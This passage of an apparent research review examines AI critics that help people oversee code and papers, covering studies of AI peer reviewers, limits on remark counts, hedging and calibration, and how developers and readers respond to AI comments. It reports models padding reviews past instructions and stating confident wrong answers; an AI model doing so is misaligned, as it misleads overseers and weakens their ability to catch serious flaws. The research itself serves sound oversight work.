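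Sun and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness to the prompts. ChatGPT-CodeReview's standard prompt is a short request for a brief review, while ai-pr-reviewer's is more than 400 words long and includes an instruction to avoid generalities. The prompts may well matter, but the comparison can't show how much, because ChatGPT-CodeReview mostly ran on GPT-3.5 and ai-pr-reviewer almost always ran on GPT-4.

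Developers acted on only 6.5% of the comments from the tool ai-codereviewer, though it made fewer general comments than the human reviewers did. Even among specific comments, they acted on between 1% and 25% of those from AI tools and about 75% of those from people. The table therefore does not support the conclusion that developers ignored the AI tools because the tools were vague. Some of the neglected comments must have been wrong and others trivial, and some may have been good advice. The researchers did not rate importance, so we cannot tell these apart from their data.

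### Forty-five scientists rate AI reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had experts rate the importance of individual review remarks. The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and up to three of the published referee reports on each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then reviewed the same early manuscripts. The models could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. Forty-five scientists in the papers' fields spent 469 hours rating the resulting 2,960 human and AI remarks.

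For each remark, a scientist first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, the scientist chose one of three levels of significance:

- Significant: an insightful point that would help improve the paper.
- Marginally significant: a typo, a matter of style or something similar that may as well stay in the review.
- Not significant: a point so minor that the review would be better without it.

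Remarks in the top two levels were then rated for evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

On average across the papers, 92% of the best human reviewer's remarks were correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI reviewers. The AI reviewers' correct remarks were more significant, averaging 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 1.39 for the best human's. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also backed up their remarks slightly better. Scientists gave full marks for correctness, significance and evidence to 60% of GPT-5.2's remarks and 48% of the best human reviewer's.

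The published counts also show how many remarks fell short on correctness or significance. (Two scientists rated some of the papers, and remarks on those papers count twice.)

| Reviewer | Ratings | Incorrect or unclear | Better removed | Marginal | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1,139 | 6% | 15% | 29% | 50% |
| Worst human | 833 | 14% | 28% | 25% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 13% | 7% | 21% | 59% |
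| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 15% | 7% | 22% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 17% | 6% | 23% | 54% |

The argument's second premise was that critics make many remarks that should not affect the decision. These figures weaken that premise, since scientists found most of each AI reviewer's remarks significant and thought only about 7% should be removed. But a remark was significant in this study if it would help improve the paper, which is a lower bar than identifying a serious flaw. All 82 papers were eventually published, so presumably few had a flaw that should have permanently kept them out of the journal.

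The scientists' written comments were less favourable. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 groups. The largest group, with 54 comments, was about reviewers treating normal practice in a field as a defect. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper. In these two groups, which make up 38% of the complaints, the AI reviewers usually had the facts right but misjudged how much they mattered.

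One of the papers reported a measurement by a particle physics experiment at CERN. GPT-5.2 objected that not enough detail about the analysis had been published for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated the remark agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because research groups at CERN keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it with a paper. The remark was inflated because of ignorance of the field. A shorter critique might still have included it, because it looks like a strong point by general standards of open science.

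Other remarks looked more pedantic than they were. Reviewing a paper about using neural networks to model electrons, GPT-5.2 objected that a formula gave two different quantities the same label. It then opened the authors' code, which could run the calculation in two ways, and showed that a reader could not tell from the paper which one they had used. This mattered because the method was the paper's main contribution. None of the other reviewers, human or AI, had checked this, and the scientist was impressed.

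Those complaint counts cover only AI reviewers, so they do not show that AI critics inflate minor points more often than people do. The scientists could also easily tell which remarks came from AI, because each AI remark was a claim followed by quotations and commentary, while each human remark was a plain paragraph. That may have affected the ratings in either direction.

The AI reviewers also repeated one another. When Kim and colleagues compared remarks from two AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. A repeated remark may reassure a reader that the point is sound, but it adds nothing else, and 28 of the complaints were about this redundancy. About a quarter of the AI remarks had no human counterpart. These were about as likely as the others to be correct, but the correct ones were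 somewhat less likely to be highly significant (58% against 64%).

### The limit of five remarks

The human and AI reviewers had slightly different jobs. The models had instructions to write at most five remarks, all on significant issues and with the most important first, and to write nothing if they found no such issues. The journals' referees had no such limit, and referees commonly list small corrections along with their main objections. AI reviews averaged 4.2 remarks. Human reviews averaged 8.8, and one had 72.

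Kim and colleagues call the limit "a stricter bar for AI". It is stricter on the number of problems a reviewer can report, but it makes a high average significance easier to achieve, because a reviewer who drops the weakest remarks raises the average. Judging by the counts, the best human reviewers made about ten remarks per paper, and scientists rated about five of them significant. If those reviewers had been limited to five remarks and had chosen them well, most would have been significant and the AI reviewers' lead might have disappeared. In fact, the best human reviewers made more than twice as many significant remarks as any of the AI reviewers.

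The worst human reviews are a better argument for choosing which remarks to include. They received 272 ratings of "significant", slightly more than any AI reviewer did, but they contained many more remarks. An author had to read about three remarks in these reviews for each one that mattered, and fewer than two in an AI review. But the AI reviews may not have saved the author any time, because their remarks were long, with several sentences of commentary on each quotation.

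Although the prompt told the AI reviewers to leave out marginal or insignificant remarks, about a third of their correct remarks were of this kind. The shortest AI review had two remarks, and half of the reviews had at least four. Either every manuscript had significant problems, which is possible before peer review, or the models tended to avoid writing nearly empty reviews.

In a later test, Kim and colleagues raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five remarks to fifteen, and the average number it made rose from 3.6 to 7.4. An AI judge gave full marks to 94% of its remarks under the lower limit and 95% under the higher one. The model also raised more of the human reviewers' best points, 42% instead of 27%. The limit of five therefore seems to have mainly kept good remarks from the reader, though the judge was probably too lenient. It gave full marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's remarks on nearly the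 same set of papers, while the scientists had given full marks to only 60%.

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were quite different. With a limit of five remarks per paper, it averaged 4.7 and covered 39% of the humans' best points, and the judge gave full marks to 71% of its remarks. A separate tool, OpenAIReview, ran the same model without a limit. It averaged 18.6 remarks, of which 58% received full marks, and covered 41% of the humans' best points. An author would have had to read about 14 more remarks for a gain of two percentage points in coverage. The tools differ in other ways too, so the limit may not fully explain these results. Still, a limit seems to do little harm with a critic that pads its reviews and a good deal with one that stops by itself, as GPT-5.4 did at about seven remarks when allowed fifteen.

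A limit won't help much if the critic keeps the wrong five remarks, and evidence from other kinds of work suggests that newer models still have trouble deciding what matters. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met that standard, and that in research tasks they struggled to pick out the key findings. This evidence is indirect, because picking the main result out of one's own research is a different task from picking the worst flaw in someone else's, but both require a sense of what the reader needs to know.

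### When experts disagree about what matters

Experts often disagree about how significant a correct remark is. For 27 of the papers, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate the same remarks. The two scientists agreed on whether a remark was correct 86% of the time, but when both thought it correct, they chose the same level of significance only 60% of the time. Chance would produce much of that 60%, because there were only three levels and the scientists chose some much more often than others. The published statistics imply that labels assigned at random, in the same proportions, would have matched about 42% of the time.

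The scientists had no training session to agree on where the boundaries lay, and practicing together might have brought their judgments closer. But they probably also disagreed partly because readers want different things from a paper. The details missing from the CERN paper did not matter to a physicist who knew how such collaborations work, though someone outside CERN who wanted to check the result might have considered their absence the paper's main defect.

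This disagreement limits how well any critic can leave out trivia. A critic that predicted one scientist's ratings perfectly would still have disagreed with the other scientist about 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the same remarks and chose the same level as the scientists 57% of the time, almost as often as they matched each other. Much of the remaining error may therefore have little to do with its judgement. A critic would need to know who will read the critique and what that person has to decide, which an instruction to report only significant issues doesn't specify.

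## Hedging: when expressed doubt informs and when it does not

A critic often cannot tell whether a remark is right, or whether the reader will care about it. It can express that doubt with short hedges such as "may", "possibly" or "I'm not sure, but". A reader who has time to check only some of the remarks wants to know which ones are shaky, and hedges help only if the critic uses them on those remarks and not on the others.

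### What the doubt is about

Suppose a critic writes that the backup function "may delete files you need". The critic may doubt that the flaw exists, because it is unsure which way a comparison in the code goes. It may doubt that the flaw matters, because it has worked out that the function deletes the newest files but doesn't know whether there are other copies. Or it may be sure of both and is being polite. The reader should check the code in the first case, look for other copies in the second and fix the program in the third, but can't tell from the sentence which case applies. "The function deletes the newest files; I can't see whether you have other copies" is longer but much more useful.

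A critic can sometimes replace a hedge with the condition that causes the problem. Instead of writing that the backup function "may possibly fail if the folder contains subfolders", the critic could have written "The function stops with an error when it tries to delete a subfolder", which tells the reader what to look for.

Politeness is harder to remove because people expect it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review decades of research on how people express doubt. People hedge more when they talk to a boss or a teacher, and more when the consequences are serious. Listeners seem to allow for this. In one experiment, they took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. If readers of critiques do the same, a hedge weakens a remark about lost backups less than it weakens one about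 a duplicate log line. But "possible" is vague in any case, since people use it for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%.

Language models also express doubt differently depending on their relationship to the person asking. Ulmer and colleagues varied that relationship while putting 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same, so their difficulty does not explain the extra doubt. A critic told that it is assisting a senior engineer might hedge more for the same reason, though the study did not test critics.

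### Two critics with the same ten remarks

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If a critic is well calibrated, 40% of the remarks to which it gives a 40% chance are right. It discriminates well if it gives right remarks higher confidence than wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, depends on both:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

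Here N is the number of remarks, pᵢ is the stated probability that remark i is right, and oᵢ is 1 if it turns out right and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a critique has ten remarks, of which four are right. Critic A gives every remark a 40% chance of being right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Each right remark contributes 0.6² = 0.36 and each wrong one 0.4² = 0.16, so its Brier score is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. The reader learns that about 40% of the remarks are right, but not which ones.

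Critic B makes the same ten remarks. It assigns 75% confidence to four, three of which are right, and 17% to the other six, one of which is right. It is also calibrated, apart from rounding, but its score is about 0.16. The improvement of 0.08 comes entirely from sorting the remarks into two groups with different success rates. If both groups had been right 40% of the time, a calibrated critic would have scored 0.24 again.

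A reader with time to check four remarks would start with B's first group and find three right ones. With A, the reader would have to pick four at random and would find 1.6 right ones on average. If one of the four right remarks reports a serious flaw, and each is equally likely to be the one that does, the reader checks it 75% of the time with B and 40% with A.

Two more critics show how the measures can give different results. C states all ten remarks as certain. D sorts them into the same two groups as B but is overconfident about both groups.

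| Critic | Stated confidence | Calibrated | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for all ten | Yes | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 75% for four, 17% for six | Yes | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| C | 100% for all ten | No | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| D | 95% for four, 75% for six | No | 0.38 | 0.79 |

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct remark has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.50. D has a worse Brier score than A, but a reader who used D's stated confidence only to rank its remarks, and started with the most confident, would do as well as with B.

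A's fault is that it hedges every remark equally. B is the better critic because it hedges six of its remarks much more heavily than A does. But neither score accounts for how important each remark is. If B's one mistake in the doubtful group is the remark about the deleted backups, a reader who trusts B will check that remark last.

### Whether models' words match their confidence

Real critics mostly write in words, so measuring their confidence requires converting phrases into numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models write sentences at several levels of confidence, paid people to rate how confident each sentence sounded from 0 to 100, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. They then used the small model to score how confident answers to SimpleQA sounded. SimpleQA is a set of hard factual questions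 (GPT-5 mini answered only about 20% correctly). They asked for the answers in three ways: with no mention of confidence, with an instruction to hedge when unsure, and with a request for a numerical confidence. The figures below are AUROCs.

| Model | No instruction | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
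| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Without the instruction, GPT-5's hedges were no more informative than critic A's. The instruction helped every model in the table, but it helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. The gap between Claude's stated confidence and its accuracy also shrank from 54 percentage points to 20, while GPT-5's stayed at 47. GPT-5 did much better with numbers, but Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were useless for sorting. Newer models have replaced all five, but it is probably still worth testing both forms when setting up a critic, to see which one separates right remarks from wrong ones.

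Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model got credit for declining questions it would have got wrong. Some of the discrimination in the table may therefore come from declining the right questions rather than from choosing the right hedge. In a critique, the equivalent of declining is leaving a remark out.

A model might also use hedges consistently but with its own meanings. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 80% sure, readers would misunderstand it at first but could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. They estimated how sure the model was of a sentence by having it answer the question several more times and calculating the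 share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, such as "perhaps" or "it is likely", they then averaged these shares over all the sentences that contained it.

The averages for different hedges lay close together. Liu and Cohan measure the spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which ranged from 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.29 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. If the mean were 70%, a spread of 0.2 would put most hedges between 56% and 84%. A spread of 0.08 would narrow that range to about 64–76%, and a reader would learn almost nothing from whether a model wrote "perhaps" or "probably". Larger models used each hedge more consistently across tasks, but their hedges differed even less in meaning.

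Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order of confidence across tasks, but much of that consistency came from treating the absence of a hedge as one more marker. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation between rankings on different tasks was 0.86 with unhedged sentences included and 0.39 without them. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So a reader can learn something from whether a sentence in a critique is hedged, but much less from whether the hedge is "might" or "may".

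This method measures whether a model repeats itself, not whether it is right, so it would rate a critic as confident even if the critic misread a program the same way every time. Numerical statements of confidence can also be uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were. It also recounts a 2025 finding that models were less likely to explain the probabilities when a scenario was more severe, which is when a reader would most want to know them.

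Rewriting the hedges after a model answers can partly correct miscalibrated confidence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds and correct that estimate using answers already known to be right or wrong. They then look up hedges that convey the corrected confidence and have a language model rewrite the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% across five open models. Language models rated how confident each phrase in the lookup list sounds, so the gain for human readers may be smaller.

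The correction runs every figure through the same S-shaped curve, which keeps the figures in the same order. It could make critic D's figures match critic B's by lowering 95% to 75% and 75% to 17%. But it wouldn't help critic A, because any curve would give ten remarks that all start at 40% the same new figure. Telling them apart would require some other signal of which remarks are right, such as how often the critic repeats a remark when rerun.

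### How readers respond to hedges

Hedges strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 Americans play a trivia game about capital cities that few players were expected to know. An AI called Marvin gave only the opening words of an answer, such as "I believe it's", and never the answer itself. From that wording alone, players decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

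| Marvin's opening words | Players who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "With strong degree of certainty it's" | 92% |

With so few players, 4% is one person, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. Players relied on 89% of answers with confident wording and about 10% of answers with plainly doubtful wording. They treated answers with no marker, such as "The answer is", much like confident ones, relying on 86% of them.

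People can also learn to rely on hedges that are accurate. In another version of the game, 25 new players saw complete answers and found out after each round whether Marvin had been right. When Marvin was confident only about right answers and doubtful only about wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. Critic B's readers would gain less, because its hedges are less reliable than Marvin's, and critic A's readers could learn nothing from its hedges.

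*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger, preregistered experiment on medical questions with 404 people. Tao and colleagues cite it among experiments in which reliable expressions of doubt improved people's accuracy. Participants were less likely to rely on answers hedged in the first person than on answers hedged impersonally. A critic's "I could not confirm this" may therefore make a reader more cautious than "this is unclear", even when the critic means the same thing.

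A hedge carries less weight where hedges are common. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and had them play a similar game, half in English and half in the other language. The players relied on strongly worded answers 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, and so did GPT-4o, which used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers. But the players also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than the same people did in English. A reader who sees "may" in every remark of every critique could likewise start to give it less weight, although a habit learned from one critic is surely weaker than one learned with a language.

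Within a single language, people's reliance on a phrase also depends on the phrases around it. In *REL-A.I.* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had 50 people interact with two AI systems that used the same moderately confident phrases. One system was otherwise very confident and the other very unsure. People relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the confident system and 57% when they came from the unsure one. For "I'm pretty sure it's", the difference was 20 percentage points. A moderate remark may therefore seem more confident among heavily hedged remarks than among bold ones.

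Hedging freely may make a critic's good remarks stand out, but it can also make people less willing to use the critic. People rated the competence of the system that expressed doubt at 2.5 out of 5, against 3.4 for the other system, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the other. Overseers who can switch a critic off may do so before they learn how to interpret its hedges.

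### When the hedges go and the errors stay

Telling a critic that hedges everything to be direct can make it worse. If only the wording changes, critic A becomes critic C, whose Brier score is two and a half times as bad. The ten remarks are the same and six are still wrong, but the reader is no longer warned that most of them are wrong.

The false alarm in the backup critique shows how a missing hedge can do harm. A reader who believes the unhedged claim that os.listdir returns full paths deletes the call to os.path.join. The program then looks for each file in the folder it is running from. It usually stops with an error, but if that folder contains a file with the same name, the program may delete the wrong one. If the critique had read "I think, but have not checked, that os.listdir returns full paths", the reader would probably have looked it up.

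Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of false confidence in the trivia game by having Marvin give five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Players relied on them 73% of the time. Over the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was reliable again, but players made the right choice only 86% of the time. The false confidence had also made them more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

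Too much doubt did more harm at first than later. When Marvin hedged five right answers, players chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds, compared with 76% for the overconfident Marvin. Their accuracy later recovered to 98%. With only 25 players in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but research on people is consistent with this pattern. Ulmer and colleagues report that confident speakers are persuasive until someone proves them wrong, and that people who hedge keep more trust after a mistake.

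When Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark its confidence on multiple-choice questions, about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied the error rate in each language by how often people relied on strong wording in that language, and estimated that people would rely on a wrong answer in 7% of strongly worded cases in English and 12% in Japanese. Training can make confident errors more common if it rewards stated confidence whether or not the answer is right.

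Applying the rates from the first trivia game to the ten remarks gives a rough idea of both dangers. Suppose that readers accept 86% of plain remarks and 10% of hedged ones without checking, and that B plainly states the four remarks that are more likely to be right and hedges the other six.

| How the critic words its remarks | Right remarks accepted, of 4 | Wrong remarks accepted, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
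| Hedges all ten | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| States four plainly, hedges six | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| States all ten plainly | 3.4 | 5.2 |

When a critique is written without hedging, readers accept the most correct remarks, but they also accept almost every wrong one. Selective hedging keeps most of the benefit and avoids about three quarters of the harm. Hedging every remark avoids the harm by making the critique nearly useless, unless the reader checks the hedged remarks.

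That last condition matters because players who didn't rely on Marvin could only look the answer up, while an overseer who doubts a remark can also skip it. If hedges make overseers check, a critic that hedges everything wastes their time but leads to few bad decisions. But if overseers skip hedged remarks, they miss the serious ones too. We can't tell from the trivia game which happens, and it probably depends on how many other remarks are waiting and how soon the overseer has to decide.

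### Hedges in reviews

Nearly all this evidence concerns short answers to factual questions. No published study appears to have measured whether hedges in AI-written critiques of code or papers fall on the remarks that are wrong. The nearest evidence comes from human peer review. Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, collected about 34,000 reviews from conferences on deep learning and language processing. Reviewers at these conferences rate their own confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolute certainty). The researchers trained a model to identify sentences that express uncertainty, which it did with 88% accuracy, and counted those sentences.

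| Reviewer's stated confidence | Sentences per review | Hedged sentences per review | Share hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| 3 | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 27 | 5 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the published whole-number averages, so its small differences mean nothing. Reviewers who were certain hedged about as large a share of their sentences as reviewers who were guessing. This suggests that hedging is an exception to Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the text of reviews agrees well with the reviewers' confidence.

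Politeness probably explains much of this. "Would", "can" and "could" were among the most common words on the researchers' list of hedges, and reviewers use them to make suggestions ("it would help to add a comparison") as well as to express doubt. "Seems" looked more like a sign of doubt, accounting for 11% of the uses of the ten most common hedge words in the least confident reviews and 6% in the most confident. An AI critic trained on human reviews may have learned to use "could" even when it isn't expressing doubt, and a tool that counts hedges would then count politeness as uncertainty.

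Reviewers gave one confidence score for the whole review, so these data cannot show whether the hedged sentences were wrong more often than the others. Testing this directly would take fairly little work. Someone could use the 45 scientists' verdicts on the AI reviews to compare how often hedged and plain remarks were correct, and calculate an AUROC for each AI reviewer.

Models may also read critiques, and they too react to hedges. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on rewritten versions of the same papers. Adding hedges consistently lowered the scores, while adding expressions of certainty did not reliably raise them. These hedges were in the papers rather than in critiques, but an AI overseer with the same bias would give a hedged remark less weight than it deserved.

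The question-answering results about models seem the safest to apply to critiques. If a model's hedges barely separate right answers from wrong ones on trivia, there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better on code, where it is harder to say what counts as right. They might do better if the model can run the program and check a claim before making it. A tool that hides remarks below a confidence threshold also needs confidence levels that separate right remarks from wrong ones, since a threshold applied to critic A would keep all ten remarks or none.

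The results about readers apply less well to critiques. Zhou and colleagues picked questions that players could not answer, whereas a programmer can check a remark against the line of code, so its wording should matter less. But Marvin gave one answer at a time and a critique presents ten remarks at once, so a busy overseer has to choose where to begin and may choose by tone.

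## Whether readers act on the serious remark

The argument's third premise is that trivial, generic and hedged remarks make an overseer less likely to act on a serious one. This may not hold, because readers might skip weak remarks with almost no effort, or a long list of complaints might make them look harder at the work. No published study appears to have tested the premise directly, but several have tested something close to it.

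### What developers do with AI comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. In many of them, the reviewer suggested exact replacement code. Developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. The rates were similar for suggestions that addressed defects, at 16.7% for AI reviewers and 53.7% for people, although only 616 of the human suggestions addressed defects.

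A remark counted as adopted only if a later change to the same line brought the code closer to the suggested text than to the original, and the new code remained in the finished program. If a developer agreed with a remark but fixed the problem in some other way, the remark usually would not count.

A looser test gives much higher figures. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI tools in 341 Python projects and counted how many of the discussions somebody had marked as resolved. The share was 72.9% for GitHub Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex. But marking a discussion as resolved takes one click and changes no code. A developer may do it after fixing the problem, after deciding that there is no problem, or just so that the changes can be merged, since a project can block merging while discussions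 remain open.

Most of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what they counted. In one study, developers adopted the replacement code in 16.6% of the comments that included it. Cynthia and colleagues classed 75.5% of such comments as useful, meaning that a person had marked the comment as resolved or said that the issue was dealt with. The projects also differed, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size. Sun and colleagues checked whether the code changed as a comment had asked and found rates between 1% and 19% for AI tools, much closer to the 16.6% adoption rate.

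Other measures of code review are just as sensitive to definitions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared how often someone independent reviewed changes written by AI agents and by people. The rate for agents was higher or lower than the rate for people depending on whether the developer who had set the agent to work counted as independent.

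### Why a neglected comment is not a buried flaw

A low adoption rate would be good news if most of the unadopted suggestions were wrong. *Human-AI Synergy* examines why developers turned suggestions down, using a sample of 383 AI suggestions that someone had answered but nobody had adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code, and 16.4% were unnecessary. In another 24.0% of cases, the developer acted on the remark but made a different fix, which the adoption rate counts as ignoring it.

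Somebody had replied to each of these suggestions, so none can have gone unread. The sample therefore leaves out unanswered comments, where a buried flaw would most likely be. Most AI comments get no answer. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment.

Cynthia and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their data contained 15,652 unresolved comments, of which only 1,056 had received a reply. They read 470 of these discussions. In 112, the developer defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 the developer said the AI was wrong. Only 11 developers dismissed the comment as worthless. In 114, about a quarter, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. We don't know whether anyone read the roughly 14,600 comments that received no reply.

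A comparison with human reviewers does not solve the problem, because a human reviewer can often refuse to approve a change until the author responds, and most authors would rather not ignore a colleague. Some of the gap in adoption must come from these pressures rather than from the quality of the remarks or the clutter around them.

Developers adopted 16.7% of AI suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about tidying up working code. The similar rates could mean that developers were bad at telling serious suggestions from trivial ones, but AI reviewers may also be wrong more often about defects than about tidying. Developers didn't favor suggestions about defects from human reviewers either.

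Cynthia and colleagues found that longer comments were slightly less likely to be useful. The median length was 356 characters for useful comments and 405 for the others. In a statistical model that allowed for other features of a comment, such as whether it included replacement code, the odds ratio for usefulness was 0.93 for each unit of the logarithm of length. The ratio was 0.86 for comments about functional defects, and length had no significant effect for comments about matters such as naming and documentation.

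Developers dealt with about 67% of the comments about functional problems. If the model used natural logarithms, as is usual, these ratios mean that doubling the length of such a comment would lower its chance to about 64%. Long comments may also be about harder problems, which would produce the same pattern even if every developer read to the end. The model was weak overall, with an AUROC of 0.58.

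More importantly, this result is about the wordiness of a single remark. The third premise is about how many other comments the AI made on the same change and how many of those were trivial, and the model included neither. The data could probably show, at least roughly, whether developers fixed fewer of the serious defects the AI correctly reported when ten other comments surrounded the report than when two did.

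### Contractors who edited a critic's draft

The best evidence that readers can filter a critique comes from OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a draft critique from the model and asked them to turn it into their own. The contractors often deleted remarks or kept them unchanged, but less often reworded them or added new ones.

The contractors' edited critiques had fewer nitpicks and false alarms than CriticGPT's own but were about as likely to cover all the clear and severe problems. If the contractors had deleted remarks at random, they would have removed serious ones too. Deleting two of four remarks at random, for example, removes the only serious one half the time. New remarks may have made up for some losses, but the contractors added few, so they were probably choosing fairly well which remarks to delete.

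This counts against a strong version of the third premise, that readers cannot find the serious remark among the weak ones. But the contractors worked under favourable conditions. The programs and drafts were short, and the contractors could run the code and usually spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

The contractors also had to produce a critique, so they had to decide what to do with every remark in the draft. A programmer who wants to merge a change by the end of the day doesn't have to do that, and can stop after three trivial remarks without reading the fourth.

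### False alarms and the habit of not responding

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who work with alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off. The alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which their alarms were genuine, so students in the 25% group responded to about a quarter of them. Most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

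Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are genuine works badly if the alarms all look alike. Someone who responds to a random half of them also ignores half of the genuine ones. Unlike these alarms, remarks in a critique come with an explanation, so a reader can often tell from the text that one is trivial. Remarks that report a nonexistent problem are harder to recognise, so they probably do more than nitpicks to make readers ignore serious remarks.

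*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic software alerts in their ordinary work. For each additional reminder in the same visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30%. It fell by a further 10% for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. This is close to what the third premise predicts, but the number of reminders was not randomly assigned. Patients who trigger many reminders tend to have complicated illnesses, and a clinician may have good reasons to set more of the advice aside.

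The effect does not appear everywhere. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for it in air traffic controllers' responses to 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored more genuine ones or reacted more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

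The controllers could see the aircraft themselves, so they did not depend on the warning to learn of the danger. A programmer who knows the code well may be in a similar position. An overseer who relies on the critique because the work is too long or difficult to inspect is more like the students, and critiques are supposed to be most useful to this kind of overseer.

### Rare targets

Trivial remarks also make serious ones a smaller share of the total. Suppose that one program in ten has a serious flaw, that the critic always mentions it, and that every critique contains five remarks. Then one remark in fifty is serious. If the critic kept only the most important remark in each critique, one in ten would be serious.

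People are bad at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

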